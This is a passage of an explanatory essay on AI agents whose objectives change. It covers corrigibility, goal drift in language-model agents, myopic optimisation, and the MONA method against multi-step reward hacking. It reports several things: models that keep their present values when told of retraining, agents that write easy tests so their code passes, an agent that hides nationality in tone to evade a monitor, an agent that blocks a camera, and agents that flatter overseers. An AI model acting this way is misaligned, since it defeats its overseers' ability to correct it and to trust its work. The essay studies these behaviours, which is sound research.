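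An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep itself correctable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the agent is compensated only once it reaches a state where someone can press the shutdown button. The agent may still avoid such states, and it would dismantle the button if it had a slightly better use for the parts. It also has no reason to build the button into other agents it creates. The paper suggests basing the compensation instead on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

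Finally, indifference can make an agent less useful, because the agent does nothing before the switch to prepare for its new objective, even if preparing would take little effort. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) produces indifference in another way, by editing the world model an agent plans with. It notes that some edit will always produce indifference, because deleting every reward from the model makes the agent indifferent to everything. It is harder to remove one incentive and leave the agent able to do its job.

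### Objectives that welcome correction

An agent could instead want its developers to correct it. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose fixed aim is to satisfy the reward function its user intends. It doesn't know what that function is, and it treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

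The software agent could have a reason to seek retraining if it had an aim of this kind. Suppose it wants to build whichever project its developers intend, and thinks they are equally likely to intend the full climate model or the database. The right project is worth 10 to it and the wrong one 0. If it has to guess, its expected value is 5. If it will learn from the retraining which project they intend, its expected value is 10, so it should be willing to give up as much as 5 to be retrained.

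But then the retraining wouldn't change the agent's preferences in the strict sense. The agent would rank outcomes the same way before and after, as long as they were fully described, including what the developers intended. It would only have learned something, like the walker who hears the forecast and goes back for her umbrella. This design avoids a conflict between earlier and later preferences, rather than settling one, by making sure that the agent's deepest preference never has to change.

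That preference also has to be right from the start. The designer must specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user intends, and the agent can't check this against experience because it never observes the intended rewards. If it treats mistaken or manipulated feedback as reliable, it will learn the wrong aim. It may also want information so much that it forcefully interrogates its user, an example Everitt and colleagues mention.

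A second version avoids the need to specify this relationship. The agent works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some safe, fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then maximises that reward function. Because its actual behaviour can't alter what would have happened under the safe policy, it has nothing to gain by manipulating the user. But it has to predict what the user would have done, which may require a lot of computation.

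### Drift in language-model agents

None of these designs protects an agent from changes to its objective that nobody decided to make. Researchers have begun to measure such changes in language models that carry out long tasks, although the goals they study mostly come from written instructions rather than training.

Arike and colleagues ran stock-trading experiments on models from 2024, repeating each test 20 times. Their main score measures how much pressure to drift reduces the share of available money that an agent puts into stocks that fit its goal. If the share falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents to ignore every other goal removed most of this drift.

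That wasn't enough when the agents had to pursue profit and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly after 64. The agents were generally worse at selling stocks that no longer fitted their goal than at buying new ones that did.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were imitating what they seemed to have done before, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

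The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted such pressure, but they differed widely in how much drift they inherited from a weaker model. Over 10 runs, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over from GPT-4o mini, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal. After taking over from a version of GPT-4o mini that had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps. A smaller set of tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that these effects depend heavily on the task.

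One of their tests resembles a change of objective imposed by developers. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its instructions to make reducing emissions its goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

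The experiment can't show that the failures were goal preservation. Menon and colleagues say that the models may have missed the new instructions or chosen to disregard them. Imitation of their own earlier trades would also explain the result. Omohundro's argument concerns an agent that foresees a change and acts to prevent it, but here the change had already happened. Models that are told of a change beforehand would provide better evidence. Researchers have found that some models act to keep their present values when told that they will be retrained.

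Work from 2026 has extended these measurements to other tasks. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* gave programming agents a constraint to respect over many steps. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others, which the paper attributes to the values they had learned in training, pressure from their surroundings, and the accumulated record of the task. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey, reports on a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of failure from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly connected to how full the model's working memory is.

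A single drift score can also combine different faults. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes cases where the goal is no longer in the information the agent is using from cases where the goal is still there but the agent has lost track of which object it concerns. Restating the goal might repair the first fault but not the second, and either can occur without the agent forming a new preference.

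There is still no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adjustment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that an agent on a long task has to revise its intermediate goals. It is acceptable for the agent to change its priorities because of new intelligence, but it has drifted if it starts to pursue a mistaken reading of its orders. Both can produce the same change in behaviour, so a test would have to establish what the agent had learned as well as what it did.

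## Whether optimising one step at a time is coherent

A software agent objects to being retrained next month only if it cares about what happens next month. If it chose each month's action by that month's results alone, it would give up nothing to keep its utility function, and it would not need to decide whether its present or later utilities should prevail. This policy, called myopic optimisation, seems to let an agent act without an overall ranking, provided that the policy is coherent.

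### The rule and what it is not

Suppose that at step t an agent is in state s and has the utility function R_θₜ. A myopic optimiser takes the action a that maximises

E[R_θₜ(s, a, s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probability. At the following step, the agent applies the rule again with whatever utility function it then has. This is the objective in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that looks a single step ahead.

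For the software agent, building the small climate model scores 6 this month. Saving the computing time scores 0, because nothing of value arrives until next month. The myopic agent therefore builds the small model.

A sophisticated agent also builds the small climate model, but it does so because of the planned retraining. If the developers cancelled the retraining, it would save its time and build the full model next month. The myopic agent would still build the small one, even though it prefers the full model and could build it.

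Myopic optimisation and present-preference choice both use only the agent's present utility function. A myopic optimiser applies it only to the results of the current step, whereas someone who acts on present preferences applies it to everything he cares about, however distant.

Optimising one step at a time also differs from naive planning, which is what "myopia" means in the title of Strotz's paper. A naive agent plans ahead, which is why the naive software agent saves its time.

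The philosopher Brian Hedden holds another view that is easy to confuse with myopia. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, summarises it as the idea that only the present matters when we use reason. Hedden claims that standards of rationality apply to an agent at a moment, or "time-slice", and not to the agent over its whole existence. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view. But the agent at a moment may care about the distant future. Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) defines the expected utility of an act as the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is given the act. This definition does not restrict outcomes to the near future.

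### The case for it

The argument that myopic optimisation is coherent has four premises:

1. At each step, the agent can rank its actions by their results in that step, using one utility function.
2. Choosing the top action requires no comparison with the utilities of other times, so the agent needs no overall ranking.
3. The agent makes no plans for later steps, so it can't abandon any.
4. A sequence of actions doesn't have to meet any standard of rationality beyond those that apply to each action.

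If all four are true, it is hard to see what could be incoherent about the agent.

The main attraction of optimising one step at a time is the claim that the agent needs no comparison of utilities across times. Multiplying all the software agent's later utilities by a hundred would not change what it does in either month. An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why this can be an advantage. A system can influence a person or leave him alone. In his ordinary state, he scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once the system has influenced him, he scores them at 25 and 20, until it next leaves him alone. He always prefers being left alone. But over three steps, a system that adds up his scores will influence him twice and leave him alone only at the end, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because leaving him alone throughout would total only 15. A myopic system leaves him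 alone at every step, because 5 is more than 0 and 25 is more than 20.

The claim about plans is nearly true. A myopic optimiser gives the current step a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. At step 1 it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 0 and 0, but at step 2 it gives them weights of 1 and 0. Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency requires the later weights to be a multiple of the earlier ones, and the agent fails it because no multiple of 0 is 1. The failure is mild because at step 1 the agent is indifferent between all the ways it could continue, so its choice at step 2 never goes against an earlier preference about how to continue.

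Looking slightly further ahead can be worse than optimising one step at a time. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which weighted the current step and the next one equally, never collected its reward, whereas a one-step optimiser would take the reward of 1/2 available at the first step.

### Can a sequence of choices be irrational?

The most controversial premise is that a sequence of choices doesn't have to meet any standard of its own. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives the example of someone who trades a banana for an apple, trades back, and ends up worse off. This seems irrational, but it isn't obvious that either trade broke a requirement when it was made. If neither trade was irrational by itself, the person must have violated a requirement that applies only to behaviour over time.

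*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) discusses people who can foresee that their own desires will lead them to ruin. Hedden denies that the sequences of choices that lead there are irrational, based on his account of what an agent's options are. Someone having found a cure for cancer two weeks ago would have a very high expected utility, but nobody can now bring that about, so it isn't an option. In his 2012 thesis, Hedden argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that an agent's options must depend only on its beliefs and desires. He concludes that an agent's only options are the decisions it can make now.

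On this account, the software agent can decide this month to save its time, but it can't do next month's work now. Saving the time and then building the full model is never one of its options, so the agent isn't irrational for not choosing that sequence.

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* also argues from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the woman. But we can use each copy's evidence to work out what it should believe without settling that question, so Hedden thinks the requirements of rationality shouldn't refer to personal identity.

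One objection is that we expect a rational person to be fairly stable. Hedden describes a physicist, Frank, who switches interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and afternoon tea without learning anything new. Hedden can explain Frank's mistake without a rule about changing one's mind. In his view, people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs, so Frank must have had the wrong beliefs for part of the day. An agent that meets the requirements at each moment will therefore be generally coherent over time as a by-product.

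This explanation works well for beliefs, the paper's subject, but less well for preferences. Frank's evidence connects what he should believe at breakfast to what he should believe at tea. Nothing similar connects the software agent's preferences before and after retraining, because retraining changes them without giving it new evidence. Both versions of the agent could satisfy every requirement that applies to them at the time and still undo each other's work.

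Other philosophers reject Hedden's view altogether. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that rational norms can govern processes that take time. Hedden's reply, *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Reasons without Persons* objects that finishing a degree means choosing a subject and staying committed to it, which seems to require rationality over time. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, treats it as an open question whether any requirements truly apply across times.

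Even if Hedden is right, his view gives myopic optimisation little support. DiGiovanni draws on it in *Against dynamic consistency* to doubt that rationality requires an agent's choices at different times to be consistent with each other. That would excuse the software agent for failing to coordinate with its successor, but it wouldn't give the agent any reason to ignore results next month that it already cares about.

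### Zero is a weight too

A myopic optimiser gives every later step a weight of 0. This is still a way of weighting different times, and it needs as much justification as any other.

The software agent's utilities already account for how it feels about waiting, so we can't justify counting next month's 10 as 0 by saying that distant results matter less to it.

Another defence of myopic optimisation is that the agent can't compare its present utilities with its later ones. This may be true, but it doesn't justify giving later results no weight. The full model does better than the small one on both sets of utilities. The agent can therefore rank the two models without comparing the sets, but a myopic optimiser doesn't take this into account.

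Developers may have a good reason to build a myopic agent. Carroll and colleagues describe the motive as making a system unaware of the future, so that it has no incentive to influence later rewards. But an agent that wants the full model and could get it still has no reason of its own to prefer the small one.

### How long is a step?

The recommendation also depends on how we divide time into steps. The following table shows what the rule recommends for the software agent with steps of three different lengths, assuming the small model takes a month to build and is worth nothing until then.

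| Length of a step | Scores on the first step | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 for every action | The rule recommends nothing in particular |
| One month | 6 for the small model, 0 for saving the time | Builds the small model |
| Two months | 10 for saving the time and building the full model, 6 for the small model, 0 for saving the time and building the database | Builds the full model |

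The agent has the same utilities and opportunities in every row. If the right choice depends on the length of a step, the agent needs a reason to use one length instead of another. Software may have a natural cycle, but that doesn't mean only the results of one cycle matter.

The two-month result also assumes that the agent can't reconsider halfway through. Carroll and colleagues make a related distinction between two meanings of a planning horizon. An agent might plan for a fixed period and carry out the whole plan, or it might look the same distance ahead each time but replan after every action. If the software agent looked two months ahead but reconsidered each month, it would behave like a naive agent, saving its time and then building the database after retraining. If it instead acted in two-month steps, it would get the same result as a resolute agent.

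Whether a real system is myopic also depends partly on what we count as a step. Training a chatbot on human ratings looks myopic if a step is one turn of a conversation, because the training optimises the rating of the next reply and nothing later. If a step is one token, the same training optimises a long sequence of steps that a rater evaluates at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare this training to their final-reward objective when they count each token as a step.

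### Which utility function scores the step?

The myopic rule scores each step by the utility function held at the start of the step, but an action can change that function before the step ends. Bob, for example, scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 beforehand but would score it at 100 afterwards. A myopic optimiser that uses his initial function would not expose him, but one that uses his function at the end of the step would. Since looking only one step ahead does not by itself prevent the exposure, the rule's use of the initial function needs a separate justification.

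The problem arises for chatbots too. Carroll and colleagues say that a rating of a chatbot's reply could represent the rater's preferences either before or after he reads it, depending on how one models the feedback.

Shorter steps would help, since the agent's utility function is less likely to change within each one. But very short steps often contain nothing the agent cares about, as the one-day row of the table shows, and no single length avoids both problems in every case.

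### Scores that look ahead

Developers could reward progress on days that would otherwise have no reward, for instance by giving the agent a small reward each day for getting closer to a finished model. The agent would then have a reason to start work, but each day's reward would depend on an estimate of what will happen later.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video recommender. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Such a system makes only one recommendation at a time, but how long the user watches also depends on its later recommendations. Suppose engineers repeatedly deploy the system, record how long people watch, and use the records to improve its predictions. Each round estimates the long-term results of the system's current choices and adjusts the choices to improve those results. If the estimates are accurate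 enough, the system ends up making the same recommendations as one that plans for the whole session.

Carroll and colleagues point out that real recommenders are more complicated. Accurate estimates are hard to get, conditions change, and companies often filter or reorder the recommendations. But the example shows that choosing one action at a time doesn't make a system myopic if the score for each action includes its expected later effects.

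The software agent would face its original problem again if it used such a score. By its present utilities, saved computing time is worth 10 this month if the agent assumes that it will build the full model next month, but 0 if it predicts that it will build the database. By its later utilities, the saved time is also worth 10, but on a different scale. To choose between these scores, the agent has to decide whether to predict its later choices and whether to follow its present or later preferences, which myopic optimisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

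### Good steps and bad courses of action

Suppose a second software agent has a worn machine and two months in which to use it. In the first month it can run the machine, which produces one weather forecast, or repair it, which produces nothing. In the second month the machine can produce either forecasts or translations. It will produce five if the agent repaired it and only one if not.

The agent values each forecast at 2 and each translation at 1. Between the two months, its developers will retrain it, which will swap these values. Both before and after retraining, it cares about what the machine produces in both months.

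A myopic optimiser runs the machine in the first month, because a forecast is worth 2 and a repair is worth nothing yet. In the second month it produces one translation, which is now worth 2, instead of another forecast worth 1. Each choice is the best available for that step. But the whole course of action compares badly with repairing the machine first:

| Course of action | Utility before retraining | Utility after retraining |
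|---|---|---|
| Run the machine, then produce one translation | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Repair the machine, then produce five translations | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

Repairing the machine is better by both sets of utilities, so the myopic agent violates dominance across times. A conflict with its later self doesn't explain this, because the retrained agent would choose to produce translations anyway. A sophisticated agent would get the better result without resolve or precommitment, just by predicting what it will do after retraining.

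This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to suit an agent's concerns but the series serves them badly. It also shows why Hedden's view doesn't justify the myopic agent's behaviour. In the first month, the agent could have repaired the machine, which would have led to an outcome it then valued at 5 instead of one it valued at 3. If the agent could foresee this, its first decision was a mistake even by a standard that applies only to single moments.

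If the agent cared only about the current month, its first utility function would rank running the machine above repairing it, by 2 to 0, so the repair would no longer be better by both sets of utilities. The same reasoning holds for any number of steps, as long as each utility function scores only its own step. To rank higher by every function, another course of action would have to do better on the first step than the myopic optimiser, which has already taken the best first step.

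Ties are a partial exception. An agent that cared only about the current day might do nothing for 29 days, since no action on those days would score above 0, and then have no climate model on the thirtieth. It would be indifferent to this result on the first 29 days and would prefer a different one only on the last day.

Myopic optimisation can therefore be coherent at each step for any agent that can rank the results of that step. Whether the whole course of action is also coherent depends on whether the agent has preferences about later steps. If it has none, it ignores nothing it cares about. But the original software agent already values next month's climate model at 10, so if it optimises myopically, it ignores some of its present preferences.

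## What optimising one step at a time costs

The loss from optimising one step at a time is easiest to measure when the agent's preferences don't change. If the developers cancelled the software agent's retraining, it would get the full climate model, worth 10, by planning ahead, but only the small one, worth 6, by optimising one month at a time. The myopic agent would therefore be 4 worse off, by preferences it holds throughout. The loss has no upper limit, since the myopic agent would build the small model even if it valued the full one at 1,000.

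With fixed preferences, an agent that plans perfectly over the whole period never does worse than a myopic one, because it could always choose the same actions. But an agent that plans only slightly further ahead than the myopic one can do worse. In an example from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path with a total of −91.

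If the retraining goes ahead, the software agent does no worse with myopic choice than with sophisticated choice, because both lead to the small model. Researchers have also considered making systems myopic to remove the incentive to change people's preferences for the sake of later rewards.

### Three effects of a shorter horizon

A system's horizon is the number of steps whose rewards it takes into account. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines what happens when developers change the horizon of a system that can alter what a person wants. In the paper's analysis, a policy influences the person if his reward functions develop differently under it than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence him if every optimal policy does so. The analysis mostly uses real-time reward as the objective, which is the sum of the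 scores he gives each step at the time it happens.

Shortening the horizon rules out some kinds of influence. If a manipulation takes ten steps, a system that trains on five-step episodes can never carry it out, so it can't learn that the manipulation increases its reward. The same limit applies to good influence, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

A shorter horizon can also make influencing someone score worse than leaving them alone. As before, Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at 100. If the system leaves him alone from the start, he scores each step at 10.

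| Steps counted | Total for leaving Bob alone | Total for exposing him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influencing Bob gives a higher total score only over three or more steps, so a system that looks only one or two steps ahead leaves him alone. But this protects him only if he is not already a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he scores exposure to conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100, so even a one-step system keeps showing them to him.

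Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents at first but welcomes once she has more energy. A trainer with a short horizon would not nudge her. If the exercise is good for her, this is a drawback of the short horizon, whereas leaving Bob alone seems to be a benefit.

A short horizon can also hide the later harm of influence. For example, clickbait brings a recommender more reward at first but makes users lose trust in its recommendations. Suppose a trusting user scores ordinary news at 2 and clickbait at 3, but after clickbait he scores the next item at only 1, whatever it is. A one-step system shows clickbait because 3 is more than 2. A two-step system starts with news, because news followed by clickbait gives 2 + 3 = 5, while starting with clickbait gives only 3 + 1 = 4.

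If the two-step system replans after each recommendation, it always puts off the clickbait and never shows it. If it instead carries out a fixed two-step plan, it shows clickbait at the end, because effects after the second step don't count in the plan.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, which takes many steps. The best horizon for preventing one kind of influence may therefore encourage another. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and for no even one. They regard such cases as contrived, but this one shows that shorter horizons are not always safer.

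The same effects can occur when the agent's own preferences change. If the software agent counts only this month's results, it has no reason to spend the month making itself value idle computing time. But suppose a task worth 7 this month would leave it indifferent to climate models. The agent would choose that task over the small model, even if it now cares a great deal about later climate models.

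### When influence pays in the long run

Bob's case suggests that influence becomes optimal whenever its benefits continue for long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the system influences him, and he can't go back to θ₀. There are finitely many states, and the result of each action is certain.

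Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run if the system follows policy π from state s with reward function θ. Let s₀ be the initial state and s₁ the state immediately after the influence. Theorem 1 states that if there are a policy π and a positive number ε such that

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person, then every optimal policy influences him once the horizon is long enough. In words, influence eventually pays if the best long-run average without it is lower than an average the system can get after it.

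In the proof, the system may have to take several poor steps before it can influence the person, but only finitely many. After that, it gains more than ε per step on average, so over enough steps its total gain exceeds the loss from the poor steps.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers if the system stops exposing him. If his change were permanent, the long-run averages would be 100 with influence and 10 without it. Exposing him would leave the system 110 behind after one step, but it would make up 90 on each later step, so it would be ahead after two more.

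The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 a step, while influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on down into negative numbers. Influence has the worse long-run average, but it is optimal for every horizon from 6 to 15 steps. At 6 steps it earns −10 − 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 10, while doing nothing earns 6. At 16 steps it earns 15, while doing nothing earns 16. So a developer who knew only that the theorem's condition failed could not conclude that a long horizon was safe.

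The theorem also compares averages taken from different reward functions, so it needs a common scale. Dividing all the converted Bob's scores by 20 would leave his preferences unchanged, but he would then score each exposure at 5, and influencing him would never be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real-time reward relies on such comparisons, which they regard as contested. The theorem is therefore good evidence about what a system that adds up these scores will do, but not about whether the person is better off.

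### When short-sighted training produces long-term behaviour

Developers who want a short horizon also have to make sure that training produces one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that setting the weight on future rewards to 0 sometimes fails to do this. They studied learners that improve their results by changing the data they will receive, for instance by changing what users like instead of predicting it better.

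In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A myopic agent should defect, so the experimenters counted cooperation as a failure, even though it earns more in the long run.

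A standard learning algorithm that gave no weight to future rewards passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its current reward, but large populations often learned to cooperate.

Learners sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so the longer period over which selection can operate does not fully explain their cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward when the selection process compares it with others. Selection then favours cooperation without any learner planning for it.

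A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. The researchers also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They gave the future no weight and used no selection process. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimates drew mainly on defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. This could make cooperation look as good as defection.

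The researchers also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing someone an article increases their interest in similar ones, and that people use the service more if they like what it recommends. In 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When learners with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training changed interests more only if accuracy was above 60 per cent.

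A remedy called context swapping moves each learner between copies of its environment, so that another learner benefits from any change the first one makes. This greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't work well in the news simulation.

These tests were small and artificial, and the researchers built the possibility of influence into them, so they don't measure how often real recommenders manipulate people. But they show that giving future rewards zero weight in the learning rule isn't enough to make the trained system myopic. A developer has to examine the whole training process, including how it selects between learners and what data it gives them.

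### Adding an overseer's foresight

Myopic systems would be more useful if someone else did the planning. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), in which the agent optimises one step at a time but an overseer rewards actions that seem likely to help later. At each step, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

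where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, instead maximises the current reward plus all expected later rewards.

Suppose the overseer gives an approval of 10 to the software agent's saving its computing time, because the agent could then build the full climate model. Saving now scores 0 + 10 and building the small model scores 6, so the myopic agent saves its time. Next month it builds the full model if its rewards then favour doing so.

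The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. It targets hacks that need several steps, in which an early action helps only if a later one exploits it. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. To isolate the effect of the horizon, they gave both methods the same rewards at each step.

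In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded it for writing correct and valid tests, but not for covering the problem well. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the agent to write easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent got high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Agents trained with MONA got lower rewards but wrote better code.

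The loan environment also had two steps. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationalities but left everything else the same, its reward fell sharply. The change made no difference to agents trained with MONA, which scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

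The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. An agent can get a second reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but one-step agents trained with MONA pushed in a single box.

These comparisons are good evidence that shortening the horizon removed the hacks, because nothing else differed. They are weaker evidence that an overseer can replace an agent's foresight. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task properly. In the loan environment, the approval apparently did little, because the results hardly changed when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality.

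Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents briefly tried this but ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA.

### How much performance the method gives up

A myopic agent will nearly always get less of the measured reward than one trained on the total. In the programming environment this loss was harmless, because the extra reward came from cheating. But an agent can also earn extra reward with a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in their second game. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it,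 so MONA would probably not have taught an agent to play it.

How much the agent loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the expected future reward from following an optimal policy, the myopic agent's policy is also optimal. If it equals the expected future reward from following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. These results assume that the agent optimises perfectly and that the approval is exact.

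An agent with a slightly longer horizon can tolerate less accurate approval. When the researchers added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, one-step agents became less reliable, but agents that looked several steps ahead could still complete the task. Agents that looked too far ahead blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon produced good performance without hacking. The researchers could find that horizon easily because they could recognise the hack. Developers would find it harder to choose a horizon if they couldn't detect the hacks, and those are the hacks MONA is meant to prevent.

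In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace the exact approval with one learned from examples. He trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares his best run with figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

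| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned approval, the agent didn't hack, but it usually failed to do the task at all. The reason is unclear, but the agent may have needed more training, since Heath's best run used 1,536 training steps and the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has learned very little will rarely manage to block a camera, so the absence of hacking isn't strong evidence that the learned approval was safe.

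All these tasks are short. Both language-model environments have two steps, and Camera Dropbox stops after 50. On a task with thousands of steps, an overseer would have to judge how each action contributes to a distant result, and small errors in those judgements could add up. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose hacks people might not detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor.

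MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. A myopic agent seemed to have no reason to choose one step length over another. This advice gives developers a reason based on what the overseer can judge, rather than on what the agent wants.

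### Where the approval comes from

The overseer can supply foresight in several ways, which Farquhar and colleagues rank roughly from safest to least safe. The safest is to imagine completing the task personally and approve only actions that would help. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive method, which they expect will often be right, is to judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task. The overseer could also consult a prediction market or a research team, but would then have to trust their predictions.

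Basing approval on what actually happens is riskier. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the copy used this in its decisions. If the overseer played out the agent's whole plan in the real world and rewarded the result, the method would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

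The overseer of a myopic agent has to predict which actions will work instead of waiting to see, which makes foresight harder to provide. If nobody can predict this well, the agent has no other source of foresight, and developers must either accept worse results or lengthen its horizon.

An overseer with good foresight could correct the clickbait problem. In the example, clickbait scores 3 and news scores 2. If the overseer foresees the loss of trust and gives clickbait an approval of −2, its score falls to 1 and the recommender shows news. An overseer who doesn't foresee the loss will approve the clickbait, and the system will do the same harm.

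Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the training process, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but not later ones. It therefore has no reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist so that he will approve of more later. But it still has a reason to flatter or mislead an overseer if this wins approval for its current action.

### Overseers whose preferences change

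An overseer's approval is a judgement about the future, so it depends on what the overseer wants to happen. If the overseer's preferences may change, someone must decide whether to base approval on present or later preferences.

Suppose the software agent's developers also oversee it. They want a climate model now, but next month they will want a protein database and will then approve actions based on that new preference. If they ignore this change, they will approve saving the computing time for the full climate model. The agent will save it, and next month they will approve using it for the database instead. The developers will have chosen naively, although the agent only did what scored best at each step.

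If they foresee the change, they have the same options the software agent had. They can approve the small climate model now, resolve to approve the full one next month, or follow their later preferences and save the time for the database.

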